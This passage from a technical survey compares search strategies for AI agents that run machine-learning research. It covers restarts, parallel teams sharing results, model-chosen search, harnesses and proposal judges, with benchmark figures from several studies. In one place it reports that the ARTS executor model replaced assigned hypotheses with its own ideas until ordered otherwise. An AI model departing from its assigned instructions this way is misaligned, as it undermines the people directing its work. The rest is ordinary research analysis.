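| One agent | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| Four parallel agents | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| Team of four | 1.4% | 9.2% |

Forgetting the old history also cut model fees by 38 to 49%. Over the first ten proposals, the typical edit was 40 lines in sessions that forgot the history and 6 lines in sessions that continued with it. Both versions started with the same best candidate, so a lack of easy improvements can't explain the difference, and the old history must have been making the agents more cautious.

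This is the best evidence that an agent's history contributes to its plateau, but it comes from one task with three repetitions. The team's gain after forgetting had a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points, so we can't tell whether forgetting helps a team more than it helps separate agents.

A software development experiment gave weaker results. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, had agents rebuild three large programs, including a tool for comparing files. They compared an agent that resumed its old conversation with a series of new sessions that inherited the same code. With both models tested, the new sessions made faster progress at first on all three programs. The new sessions finished clearly ahead on only one program, and only with the newer model. Most comparisons had one to three runs, but restarting may often get an agent to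 the same result sooner without leading to a better one.

### When to restart

One rule is to restart an agent when its score stops rising, as AdaptiveSearch does when it switches to branching. When Cai and colleagues tried this, 15 of 25 runs used up their budget before the rule detected a plateau. Tiny improvements kept resetting the count toward a plateau, even when the agent was only making minor adjustments to an old idea. Waiting long enough to confirm a plateau may also leave too little budget for the new branches.

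They therefore switched to fixed restart points. In early tests on AHC014, single runs and runs with the plateau rule both averaged 21.3. Forking once at 50% of the budget gave 27.0, and forking at 33% and 66% gave 41.0. The fixed schedules beat single runs on all six tasks tested, though neither schedule was always better. Each schedule often had only one or two runs.

Each restart tends to gain less than the one before. On AHC014, Tan and colleagues' team raised its average score by 11.2% in the round after the first forget, 4.8% after the second and 1.7% after the third. Some of this progress would have happened without forgetting, but the pattern suggests that adding more and more restarts to a fixed budget won't help much.

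Restarting too early can do harm, especially if the agent loses all its work. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) tested rules for abandoning coding attempts that looked likely to fail and starting again from nothing. In one set-up limited to 75,000 tokens per task, agents that continued solved 28.7% of tasks, while those with a typical restart rule solved 20.7%. Most new attempts didn't have enough tokens left to finish. Fork-and-flush avoids part of this problem by keeping the files, and its branches are much longer. On polyomino, 6% of the budget is about $15 in model fees.

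*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) suggests estimating how long a session should be by comparing the benefit of continuing with the benefit of making more independent attempts. If one person makes *n* independent attempts and another makes *m* of the same kind, the first has the best result with probability *n*/(*n* + *m*). Someone who makes ten times as many attempts would therefore win 10/11 of the time, or 91%. Making a session ten times longer should improve its result at least 91% of the time. Otherwise, the tokens would be better used on separate sessions.

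The researchers gave four coding agents up to 100 million tokens per session on 14 tasks. At first, the agents often gained more from extra tokens than independent attempts would have, but later they gained less. One explanation the researchers offer is that an agent commits to an approach early in a session and improves it more and more slowly, so a lucky first choice eventually matters more than a longer run.

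On polyomino, the advantage of continuing a session ended at about 38 million tokens, so a budget of 100 million tokens should cover about 2.6 sessions of that length. Three sessions did better than one or ten. The ratings imply that the best of three would beat one long session about 82% of the time and the best of ten short sessions about 89% of the time.

On a machine-learning task about balancing the workload in a neural network, the advantage ended later, at about 58 million tokens. One, two and three sessions gave statistically indistinguishable results. The best time to stop therefore depends on the task. Liu and colleagues used 50 sessions per task to find it, which is far too many for someone who only wants to solve the task once.

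### How much to keep

Of the two restart methods, fork-and-flush keeps the whole workspace, including test programs, notes and unfinished ideas, while forgetting deletes everything but the best candidate, on the theory that this candidate already contains most of the useful progress. After forgetting, a new agent may repeat experiments that didn't work because it has no record of them. But old files can also mislead. If an agent writes "transformers don't work here" after a buggy test, every agent that inherits the note may avoid a good idea.

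Neither paper compares the two approaches directly, but both groups restarted a single agent on AHC014, with different results. When Cai and colleagues cleared the conversation but kept the files, the average score was 23.0, compared with 23.7 for an undisturbed agent. When Tan and colleagues deleted the files too, the agent gained 4.5% instead of 1.6%. The difference could mean that old files help keep an agent stuck. But the groups used different models, budgets and restart times, and single runs in the first experiment had a standard deviation of 9.2, so the comparison is only suggestive.

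Other experiments show that a record of past attempts can help if the agent can use it selectively. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of memory on ten MLE-bench competitions and 50 tasks that involved speeding up GPU programs. The best kind gave the agent a short summary of every earlier attempt and let it open the full record of any that looked relevant. This beat keeping only the most recent attempts by 1.6% to 19.2% with all three models on both benchmarks. Compressing older attempts into one running summary gained only 0.3% on average.

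Giving agents more access to past results and each other's work doesn't always help. In Zhang and colleagues' system, a program stores all the results, and an advisor agent reads a summary of them and assigns experiments to worker agents. Each worker normally sees only its own assignment, code and recent feedback. On the same processor task that Tan and colleagues used, this system averaged 1,112 clock cycles after a billion tokens. When the workers could also read the full history and each other's current candidates, the result was 1,336 cycles, which is worse than the checkpoint the system started from in some of the shorter tests. The second figure comes from a single run, but this access also slowed progress in shorter tests with three repetitions.

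These results are compatible if what matters is what a new agent reads, not what the system stores. A designer could keep every file as a backup, clear the conversation, and give the new agent the best script and a short list of measured results. The list should leave out claims such as "we have reached the limit", which may reflect the old agent more than the task. Zhang and colleagues' summary also separates ideas that ran properly but didn't help from ideas that crashed or produced incorrect output, so that the advisor doesn't reject a good idea because of a bug.

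## Parallel agents that share results

Agents that work in parallel can write their findings to a common store and read each other's as they go. When one agent succeeds, the others can start from its better script, and they can also avoid repeating its failures. But agents that read the same findings tend to try the same things next, and if they all pursue the same idea, the team searches no more widely than one agent would.

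In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) tested a simple form of sharing among agents with the same model, tools and instructions, and no leader. Each agent has its own session and a private folder, and all can read and add to a shared log. An agent begins by claiming a numbered slot and writing down its approach. If an agent with a lower number has already chosen that approach, it has to pick another. The agents then post measured results, failed ideas and instructions for reproducing their work. They are supposed to adopt another agent's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and to keep some variation of their own.

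In the image classifier example, only one agent would have to find out that doubling the network's width exhausts the GPU's memory. But if another agent posts a script with 11.1% error, an agent halfway through tuning a transformer with 12.5% error may abandon the transformer, even though it might have ended up with the lower error.

### Why sharing can be faster

Suppose a script needs three improvements in a fixed order, and two agents take these times to find them:

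| | First | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 2 hours | 9 hours | 3 hours | 14 hours |
| Agent B | 6 hours | 1 hour | 8 hours | 15 hours |
| Faster agent at each step | 2 hours | 1 hour | 3 hours | 6 hours |

If the agents work separately, the first to finish takes 14 hours. If they share every improvement at once, they finish in 6. With *X*_*ij* for the time agent *i* needs for improvement *j*, Park and colleagues write the two times as

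*T*_best = min_*i* Σ_*j* *X*_*ij* and *T*_team = Σ_*j* min_*i* *X*_*ij*.

*T*_team is never the longer of the two, provided that sharing takes no time and the agents search independently after each exchange. The second assumption matters a lot. Suppose a script needs six improvements, each of which takes one agent ten hours on average, with the same chance of success in every hour.

| Arrangement | Expected time for all six |
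|---|---|
| One agent | 60 hours |
| Fastest of four independent agents | 37 hours |
| Four sharing agents, each trying something different | 15 hours |
| Four sharing agents with two different ideas between them | 30 hours |
| Four sharing agents that all try the same idea | 60 hours |

Four agents that share results do better here than four independent agents if they keep pursuing at least two different ideas, but worse if all four converge on one. Sharing also has no advantage when there is only one improvement to find, or when nobody can tell that an intermediate step is an improvement.

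### Communicating teams against independent agents

Park and colleagues call the result of *k* communicating agents *team@k*. They compare it with *best@k*, which is best-of-N with *k* agents that each have the same resources as a team member.

The researchers first tested ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of general problem solving in which an agent must work out the rules of an unfamiliar grid game by playing it. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 25 games and counted a game as solved if any agent in the group cleared all its levels. They chose this model because they wanted one with room to improve, and newer models do far better.

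| Agents | Solved by independent agents | Solved by a communicating team | Independent agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

The communicating teams used nearly twice as many output tokens as the same number of independent agents. But matching the teams would have taken 13 and 33 independent agents, which would have used 3.8 and 4.9 times as many tokens as the teams, respectively.

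The figure of 33 is uncertain because it depends heavily on two successful attempts. Teams of five solved only four of the 25 games in any of their trials, and on each of two of those games, a single agent succeeded just once in 64 attempts. If either attempt had failed, the same calculation would have given 64 agents instead of 33. The clearest evidence for sharing comes from another of the four games, which teams of five solved 65% of the time and single agents failed in all 64 attempts.

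The next test was polyomino packing, in which shapes have to fit into a small rectangle. The paper reports several scores, each from the best run of its kind:

| Model and time limit | Best communicating team | Best single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, 3 hours | 0.945 (20 teams of three) | 0.883 (60 agents) |
| Opus 4.6, 72 hours | 0.922 (2 teams of four) | 0.893 (12 agents) |
| Sonnet 4.6, 72 hours | 0.910 (2 teams of four) | 0.891 (12 agents) |

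The three-hour score is probably the highest because it is the best of 20 teams instead of two. The three-hour comparison is also the fairest, because each side has 60 agents. All three team scores beat the previous record of 0.894, but they don't show how well a typical team does. Such scores are also possible without sharing. Cai and colleagues' forked runs averaged 94.4 out of 100 on what seems to be the same task.

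The logs of the 0.945 run show agents building on each other's work. One agent proposed placing each piece where it would touch the most occupied squares, but its program was slow and the score hardly changed for half an hour. A second agent rebuilt the method from the first one's message, without reading its code, and made it fast enough to try every orientation of each piece. This raised the score above 0.90. A third agent then counted the walls of the box as occupied squares, and further refinements raised the score to 0.945.

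The third test is closer to machine-learning research. The agents had to write the smallest possible program that recognizes handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection, with at least 99.4% accuracy on the test images. The size includes the code and the network's weights after compression. After 96 hours, a team of four agents using GPT-5.6 Sol had a 1,957-byte program, compared with 3,160 bytes for the best of four independent agents and 2,461 bytes for the best human solution.

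The team's agents started with four different designs. When one agent reached 5,329 bytes with a network that reuses the same layers nine times, the other three adopted it within ten minutes and began shrinking different parts of it. Late in the run, one agent had a 1,993-byte version when the team's best was 1,970 bytes. A greedy rule would have discarded the larger version, but the agent combined it with a smaller final layer from another agent and reached 1,959 bytes.

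The agents couldn't see the test images, but they could check repeatedly whether a program passed, so the search also favored programs that happened to do well on those images. The final program scored 99.41%, one image out of 10,000 above the 99.4% needed to pass, so its accuracy on new digits may be slightly below 99.4%. The independent agents could also check repeatedly, so this doesn't explain the team's lead.

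### Small budgets and unclear progress

Teams that communicated started more slowly than independent agents. On ARC-AGI-3, the independent agents were ahead until each agent had produced about 400,000 output tokens, and on the MNIST task they led for the first hour. Park and colleagues divided one agent's allowance of moves among a team of five, and on both games they tested, the team did worse than a single agent with the whole allowance. Each agent on the team had too few moves to discover anything worth sharing.

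Sharing also failed to help on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, though it did little harm. The official check runs only after the agents have finished, and the checks they can run themselves often cover only part of the task. Two communicating agents solved 60.7% of the tasks, while at least one of two independent agents succeeded on 62.4%. The difference is only one or two tasks, and the comparison favors the independent agents because they get credit if either answer is right, while the team can submit only one.

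### Why other studies find no benefit

Other researchers have found that teams often do no better than one agent with the same compute. In the largest such study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure. On average, a team's success rate was 0.3% lower than a single agent's, in relative terms, but the effect varied widely by task. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator raised the success rate from a single agent's 34.9% to 63.1%. On a planning game set in Minecraft, agents that worked separately and pooled their answers lowered it from 56.8% to 17.0%.

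Different agents can research separate parts of a financial question at the same time, such as company filings and news, but the planning game doesn't divide naturally in this way. In one example, a single agent crafted an item in three steps, while the team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent already solved more than about 45% of a task set. This threshold is a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explains only 37% of the variation in new cases. The threshold fits their software-engineering results, where single agents averaged 52% and every kind of team did slightly worse.

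Coordination uses up part of a team's budget. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) notes that Kim and colleagues matched the average number of reasoning tokens for single agents and teams, at about 4,800 per trial, but did not cap each trial. The single agent averaged 7.2 turns and the team with a coordinator averaged 27.7, so the team had far fewer reasoning tokens per turn.

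Tran and Kiela's *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such losses. A message between agents can omit some of what the sender knows but can't add to it, so an agent that makes perfect use of everything in its own session loses nothing by working alone. In the experiments, single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require combining several facts when both used the same number of reasoning tokens. By the same argument, teams should catch up when a single agent uses its session badly, which may often happen on research runs that last for days. *PACE* (2026) lists several similar results for agents that debate an answer, where a simple majority vote is often as good as the debate.

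Most of these tasks provide little feedback before the final answer, which could explain why the results differ from Park and colleagues'. But *The Interaction Tax* (Ann, Liu and Tan, 2026) found that even on 11 optimization tasks with exact scores, no team did better on average than the best single-agent method. It compared ten methods with matched budgets. When agents read each other's complete solutions, the average distance between their solutions fell from 0.315 to 0.229. This mostly hurt teams made up of different models, which had started with more varied ideas. The models were older (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash), and a run took only minutes, so the agents had little time to build on what they read.

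| Study and task | Reliable score during the work? | Room for successive improvements? | Effect of a communicating team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, packing and MNIST | Yes | Hours to days | Large gain |
| Park and colleagues, Terminal-Bench | Often not | Yes, but hard to verify | No gain over two independent attempts |
| Kim and colleagues, finance | Little | Work divides into parts | Large gain |
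| Kim and colleagues, planning game | Some | A few steps in a fixed order | Large loss |
| Ann and colleagues, optimization | Yes | A few rounds | No overall gain |

Differences in how researchers match budgets don't fully explain the disagreement, because the agent teams in Park and colleagues' study also won at equal token counts once they were past the slow start. The task and the feedback seem to matter more. Sharing helps if the work divides into parts, or if the agents can recognize many successive improvements and have enough budget to find them. Machine-learning research often meets the second condition, but its scores are noisier than a count of bytes. If one agent gets a lucky score and three others adopt its script because of it, the whole team ends up building on a gain that isn't real.

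### Teams that train neural networks

*An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (Shen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of organizing agents on the autoresearch task of training a small language model. The first was the ordinary single agent. In the second, three subagents tested separate changes in each round, and a coordinator tried to merge the changes if more than one helped. In the third, experts on architecture, optimizers and efficiency took turns editing one script, for six turns in total, before it was used for training. All three kept a shared record of what had worked and what had failed.

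Each training run lasted 300 seconds in one experiment and 600 in another. With 300-second runs, the subagents found seven improvements in 50 rounds and the experts found three, while the single agent soon plateaued. The paper plots the model's error but doesn't list the values, so these counts are the clearest results.

The subagents had an advantage because the researchers matched the number of rounds, not the total training time. In 50 rounds, a single agent needs at most 50 training runs, which take about four hours. Three subagents can use 150 runs, plus up to 50 more for merged scripts, for a total of nearly 17 hours. The subagents may have been no more productive per training run than the experts.

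The two kinds of team also failed in different ways. The subagents' scripts crashed least often, but the subagents kept changing the same setting, reducing the relative width of part of the network from 4 to 0.75 over many rounds. The experts made more varied changes, such as adjusting the attention pattern and the learning-rate schedule together, but their combined edits broke the script more often, for example because one expert's layer no longer fitted another's.

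*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger system from Sakana AI, which also built the earlier AI Scientist systems. A controller assigns research cycles to parallel workers. In each cycle, one agent reads the earlier results and writes a hypothesis, a plan and a checklist, and a second agent carries out the plan. Workers exchange conclusions only between cycles, and each keeps its own code and best program. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) proposes a design without a central planner, in which teams organize themselves around shared results and records of failed directions.

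Lange and colleagues tested parallel workers on the mathematics task from Si and colleagues' experiments, running each set-up three times. Two workers matched one worker's best score in less than half the time. Four workers did no better than two, possibly because they concentrated on similar small improvements.

The researchers also ran two workers without sharing. The workers that shared made faster progress and ended with more similar scores, but their final best score was only slightly higher, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. With three runs each, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The best program from the two-worker runs sometimes failed when they retrained it, which suggests that the search had partly fitted its settings to the validation data.

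### How alike the agents become

*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that shows both effects of sharing. Four Claude Opus 5.5 agents, each with eight GPUs, spent 104 hours training a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to follow instructions and solve problems. They raised its average score on hidden tests from 9.2 to 48.2, slightly above the 47.9 of the version Qwen's developers trained. After hour 21, every new best model combined training by several agents. But all four settled on the same public dataset within the first hour and tried few alternatives afterwards. Those alternatives scored lower, so the early choice may have been right. A single run can't show whether four agents that didn't share results would have found something better.

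Convergence is common in longer records too. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) analyzed more than 10,000 experiments by several agents, which specialized at first and then became more alike as they adopted the winning strategies. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tracked ten team runs, most of which settled on one family of methods partway through. The later phase still added about a fifth of the final score on average, so convergence didn't stop progress. Some of the slowdown would have happened anyway as the easy gains ran out.

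Agents that use the same model often start with the same ideas, as the experiments on independent runs showed, so sharing isn't the only reason their work is similar. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a group of agents that had to build something impressive. More than half chose one of two kinds of program, although they could have used their communication channel to divide up the possibilities.

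In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents that shared results searched differently from agents that worked independently. A group of 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 software projects, while independent agents searched assigned parts of the code. Within those parts, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The group found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21, but only 12 were found by both. Some of the difference arose because the group could also search elsewhere. Its agents also built their own tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw.

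A designer can try to keep agents different by limiting what they share. Ann and colleagues suggest exchanging scores, short descriptions of methods and reasons for failure instead of complete solutions, though they didn't test this. One encouraging example is the packing run, where the second agent wrote a much faster program after reading only a description of the first agent's idea. The whole team can also discard its history from time to time, as in the forgetting experiments, but the new agents then all start from the same script.

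## Letting the model choose what to try next

Most of the search policies so far are formulas based on scores. UCT, for example, ranks branches by their average score plus a bonus for those rarely tried. A language model could instead choose what to try next after reading the code and the training logs. A designer could also drop the outside search program and let one agent decide everything in one long session.

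Formulas take little compute and are predictable, and they avoid the risk that a model's reasoning will lead it to give up. But they use very little information about the candidate experiments.

### Bad ideas and bad implementations

A low score can mean that an idea is bad or that the agent implemented it badly, and a formula based only on scores can't distinguish the two cases. Juneja and colleagues built ARTS (Agentic Reasoning for Tree Search) to do so. In ARTS, a *scientist* model, OpenAI's o3, chooses the parent candidate and the next hypothesis, and an *executor* model, Gemini 3 Flash, writes and runs the code.

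1. Before the first experiment, the scientist reads the data, the starting script and the evaluation code, and writes down what is unusual about the task.
2. At each step, it sees a short list of all candidates with their hypotheses and scores. It can open the code, training curves and output of any of them.
3. It chooses a parent and writes several hypotheses, each with a probability. A separate program draws one at random, because the model tends to pick the first on its own list.
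4. The executor implements the hypothesis, starting from the parent's code. It has orders to follow the hypothesis as written, since it otherwise replaced it with ideas of its own.
5. The scientist adds a one-line lesson to a shared memory.

In a competition on finding ink in scans of ancient scrolls, one candidate scored only 0.165. The scientist read the log, saw that the script had set aside no validation data, and repaired the script instead of abandoning the approach.

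The earlier comparison of autoresearch's greedy hill-climbing with the UCT-based agent of Toledo and colleagues came from the same experiments, which also included ARTS and MLEvolve. ARTS had a better average than greedy hill-climbing on 18 tasks and a worse one on three. Its average was better than UCT's on 16 tasks and worse on four. The table shows some of the larger differences.

| Task | Greedy | UCT | ARTS |
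|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a car up a hill (higher is better) | 45.4 | 80.8 | 95.7 |
| Finding a way through a maze (higher is better) | 46.8 | 36.4 | 51.2 |
| Ink in ancient scrolls (higher is better) | 0.479 | 0.309 | 0.551 |
| Brain activity (lower is better) | 0.543 | 0.550 | 0.499 |
| Old Japanese handwriting (higher is better) | 0.894 | 0.872 | 0.843 |

The paper reports a 15.3% lead over the best rival on a scale where the starting script gets 0 and the best human result gets 1. Recalculating from the published averages gives a lead of about 12% over MLEvolve, which falls to about 6% without two odd tasks out of the 22. One is a simple coordination game, and the other is predicting who survived the Titanic, where every method scored at least 94% although the listed human best is 83%. All these figures use the best validation score from each run, so they include some luck.

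It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from choosing better branches. ARTS had the added benefit of o3, while the rival methods use one model, apparently Gemini 3 Flash, for both jobs. When the small model Qwen3-4B served as the scientist, ARTS did worse than UCT on eight of 12 tasks, so reading the logs seems to help only if the scientist model is good enough to interpret them.

The scientist's hypotheses were also more varied. The researchers hand-labelled 111 steps and found that 45% of ARTS's steps tried a completely new hypothesis, compared with 3% for the UCT agent. Removing the initial audit or the random draw hurt performance badly on both tasks tested. No ablation kept these parts and let UCT pick the parent, which would have isolated the effect of the choice of branch.

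### Training the scientist during the search

After hundreds of experiments, the records no longer fit into the model's context. In a second version, ARTS*, the researchers therefore trained Qwen3-4B on its own search while the search was still running. The model proposes a group of parents and hypotheses, the executor tries them all, and each proposal earns a reward:

| Result of the experiment | Reward |
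|---|---|
| No valid score | −0.5 |
| Worse than the starting script | −0.2 |
| Better than the starting script, but outside the top 30% so far | 0 |
| In the top 30% so far | 1 |

Training then adjusts a small set of added weights to make the choices that earned higher rewards more likely. The threshold for a reward of 1 rises as the search improves.

In the image classifier example, the starting script has 12% error, so an untuned transformer with 14% error receives a reward of −0.2. The training therefore discourages the kind of unfinished idea that ARTS was meant to protect. Still, rewarding single steps worked better in the researchers' tests than rewarding whole sequences of experiments, probably because it is easier to tell which choice led to the result.

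Training raised Qwen3-4B's average normalized score on 12 tasks from 0.72 to 1.01, and its inference cost was about a fifth of o3's. On the maze task, the program being trained sees only part of the maze, so it needs a network with memory. Such networks were unstable at first, and o3 repeatedly went back to simpler ones. The trained Qwen3-4B kept working on networks with memory and reached 53.0, slightly above o3's 51.2 and the human best of 52.5.

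### A plain agent against four harnesses

A *harness* is the program around a model that prompts it, runs its code and organizes its search. Brilliantov and colleagues asked how much of a harness a strong model still needs. They compared published systems with a plain agent called Malena, which works in a single session and can edit files, run commands and start background jobs. It has one tool that reports the remaining time and hardware state, and another that records finished submissions with their validation scores. If Malena stops early, it receives a short message to continue.

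The four published harnesses are more elaborate:

- MLEvolve runs a UCT tree search in which the model writes each script in one reply. It explores less as time runs out.
- AiScientist, which is unrelated to The AI Scientist, has a lead agent that calls on helpers and keeps its results in shared log files.
- Arbor has a coordinator that maintains a tree of ideas and sends other agents to test them.
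- ScienceFlow runs one or more exploring workers.

Each harness had one A100 GPU and 24 hours for each of 30 MLE-bench competitions. The table gives the medal rates with four models. A dash marks a harness-model pair with no reported result.

| Harness | Kimi K3 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malena (plain agent) | 60.0% | 62.5% | 44.4% | 17.8% |
| Arbor | 60.0% | 45.8% | 50.0% | – |
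| AiScientist | 52.2% | 47.1% | 45.6% | 20.0% |
| MLEvolve | 50.0% | 39.2% | 26.7% | 22.2% |
| ScienceFlow | – | 24.4% | 34.4% | – |

The researchers conclude that elaborate harnesses around strong models bring little benefit on current benchmarks of this kind. The clearest evidence is the plain agent's lead with GLM 5.2. With Kimi K3, the plain agent tied with Arbor on medals but had a higher average percentile, 72.8 against 68.5. Arbor's lead with DeepSeek V4 Flash is within the margin of error. A harness clearly beat the plain agent on either measure only with Gemma, the weakest model, where MLEvolve's average percentile was 10.5 points higher.

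Results were similar on a second benchmark, NatureBench, where an agent must beat the published result of a recent paper in a Nature journal. With Kimi K3 and eight hours per task, the plain agent succeeded on 26.7% of 40 tasks, AiScientist on 27.1% and MLEvolve on 11.7%.

The plain agent also won medals more often than outside search rules that started a new coding session for each candidate. Its medal rate was 6.6 percentage points higher than the UCT-like rule's (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 12.9), but their average percentiles did not differ significantly.

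The agent's records suggest that it runs its own search. It typically builds one complete program, then tests changes to it while reusing the data preparation, validation code and saved networks. Towards the end, it combines models and tries other ways to raise the score a little further. It also paces itself according to the time limit, as its scores at the same hour differed between runs with different limits.

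Adding more guidance often made results worse. Automatic messages about the elapsed time cut the medal rate from 59.4% to 48.9%. However, removing the tools for checking the time and running background jobs also cut it, to 50.6%. On 14 harder competitions, one agent won medals in 55.7% of attempts, and three separate agents sharing a machine won them in 52.4%. When the three could also message each other, the rate fell to 33.3%. Competition for the GPU doesn't explain that drop, because the three agents shared a machine in both setups.

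The long session with GLM 5.2 cost about $12 per run in model fees, compared with $2 for AiScientist, because the model rereads the whole conversation at every turn. Both are less than the cost of renting the GPU for a day, which the researchers put at $24 to $85.

There are reasons for caution. The plain agent is the researchers' own system, and they may have set it up better than the others, although they fixed several bugs in the other harnesses and tried alternative settings. ScienceFlow with DeepSeek V4 Flash won medals in only 34.4% of attempts in this comparison, while its makers reported 70.2% with the same model on all 75 competitions. Different competitions and hardware could explain part of this gap, but it's very large. The budget was also only 24 GPU-hours, and AIRA2's experiments suggest that a search policy matters more when the budget is several times larger.

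### When a fixed rule was steadier

An experiment at the chip company AMD had the opposite result. *Arbor* (Prakriya, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shares only its name with the one above. Its agents speed up the software that runs AI models. In the main comparison, they had to increase the throughput of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on four GPUs, measured on a recording of real coding-agent traffic.

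The system first measures where the software spends its time and draws up a list of 17 possible targets in five categories. A *bandit* rule, named after slot machines with unknown odds, then picks the category with the highest value of

*v* · *r* + *C* · √(ln *N* / *n*).

Here *v* is the estimated gain available in the category, and *r* is the fraction of attempts there that have succeeded, set to 0.5 before the first attempt. *N* is the total number of steps so far, and *n* is the number in this category.

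In one run, the system estimated that attention was worth 30% and a kind of operator fusion 10%. Ignoring the exploration bonus, attention starts with a score of 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15 and fusion with 0.05, so the rule switches to fusion once fewer than one in six attempts on attention have succeeded. It switched after several failures, and the agent then found a 19.4% gain. Replaying the run with values of *C* from 0 to 2.82 produced the same winning category at the same step, so the switch was due to the falling success rate, and the exploration bonus had little effect.

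The researchers compared the bandit with three other policies: a sweep, which finishes one category before starting the next; a swarm, which sends several agents to different targets at once; and an agent-driven policy, in which the model picks its own targets. Each policy used Claude Opus 4.6 with the same tools, target list and notes, and had four runs of 12 hours each.

| Policy | Average gain in throughput |
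|---|---|
| Swarm | 33.4% |
| Bandit | 30.1% |
| Sweep | 26.4% |
| Agent-driven | 14.0% |

The four bandit runs ended within 1.1 percentage points of one another, while the agent-driven runs ranged from 6.6% to 19.1%. Every bandit run beat every agent-driven run, which would happen by chance once in 70 times if the policies were equally good. The agent-driven runs all eventually reached 30%, after 16 to 30 hours.

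When the agent chose its own targets, it often left a difficult one for an unrelated part of the software. Its transcripts contained about 13 announced changes of direction per session, compared with 5.5 when the bandit assigned targets. Most of the changes under the bandit concerned how to reach the assigned target. The agent also wrote 61 lines of code per percentage point gained when it chose for itself, compared with 13 under the bandit.

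Prakriya and colleagues propose ten measures of how an agent searches. Several would suit machine-learning research just as well, including the gain per GPU-hour, the share of changes that survive testing, and the share of abandoned targets that the agent investigated before giving up. Others are less suitable. "Decisiveness" falls whenever the agent reverses an earlier decision, which is sometimes right in research. Coverage, the share of categories the agent tried, was a poor guide to gains even in this study. The sweep tried one category in five and gained 26.4%, while the agent-driven runs tried four in five and gained 14.0%.

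The bandit's success may not carry over to research as easily as the measures do. A profiler can show that attention takes up much of the running time, which gives the rule a sensible value for *v* from the start, but no similar tool can show that a better optimizer would provide 30% of the possible improvement in a classifier. The comparison also covers only one workload and one model.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because their rules choose different things. AMD's bandit assigns a topic, and the agent works out the change using notes on everything learned so far. The UCT-like rule that lost to Malena chooses an old script for a new session to start from. A research agent might benefit from an outside rule that keeps it on a hard problem for longer, even if it doesn't need one to pick its starting script.

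### Choosing among proposals before running them

A model can also reduce the number of experiments an agent needs by judging ideas before the agent runs them. Writing a training script takes minutes and running it can take hours, so an agent can write many more scripts than it can run. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) added such a judge to the greedy agent of Toledo and colleagues. The agent still extends the candidate with the best validation score, but it writes 15 possible next versions instead of one. The judge compares pairs of versions in a knockout tournament, and the agent runs only the winner.

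One kind of judge reads the plans, code and scores of earlier candidates. A second kind can also run pilot experiments for up to five minutes, for example on part of the data or with fewer passes through it. Both use the same model as the agent, Qwen3.6-27B, so a stronger model can't explain the gain.

The researchers tested both on the 20 tasks of AIRS-Bench, with 24 hours on one H200 GPU and ten runs per task. A score of 0 matches the worst result any agent had achieved, and 1 matches the best published result when the benchmark appeared.

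| How the agent chooses among 15 proposals | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| Judge that reads | 0.711 |
| Judge that also runs pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| Perfect choice by validation score | 0.748 |
| Perfect choice by test score | 0.759 |

For the two perfect choices, the researchers ran all 15 proposals and counted only the winner's running time, which no real agent could do. The reading judge achieved 42% of the possible gain by validation score, and the judge with pilot experiments 70%. Both reached the random agent's final score in about 15 hours instead of 24. A randomly chosen run with either judge beat a randomly chosen run without one about 59% of the time, and the confidence intervals start just above 50%, so the improvements are only barely statistically significant.

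Tests on pairs of old candidates from other tasks show why pilot experiments help. From reading alone, three leading models picked the better of two candidates 65 to 67% of the time. Accuracy rose to 79% with five-minute pilot experiments and only to 84% with four-hour ones. The best of 15 proposals usually has to win four rounds, so if a judge is equally accurate in every comparison, that proposal wins the tournament about 20% of the time at 67% accuracy and 38% of the time at 79%. A random draw would pick it 7% of the time.

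Even a judge that always picked the proposal with the best immediate score would have raised the score by only 0.064 to 0.075. When all the proposals come from the same parent and the same model, the best may not be much better than the rest, which is another way operators limit a search. A judge could do better if it recognized ideas worth several rounds of tuning. Foster and colleagues left the choice of parent to future work, so they didn't test whether a model would pick better branches than the greedy rule.

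### Searching over ideas

*AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that search over solutions from agents that search over ideas. Agents that search over solutions, such as AIDE, choose which script to change. Those that search over ideas choose one in plain English, and a coding agent then implements it.

The Agentic Idea Manager sorts all its ideas into groups, such as "select training data by source" and "let a language model grade the data". A model ranks the groups and the untested ideas within each. For each parallel worker, it then decides whether to explore or exploit, once when choosing the group and once when choosing the idea. In one round of a task on choosing training data, two workers both took the top-ranked group. The worker with a highly ranked idea scored 0.119, while the worker with an idea ranked fifth of six scored 0.377, which matched the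 best score so far.

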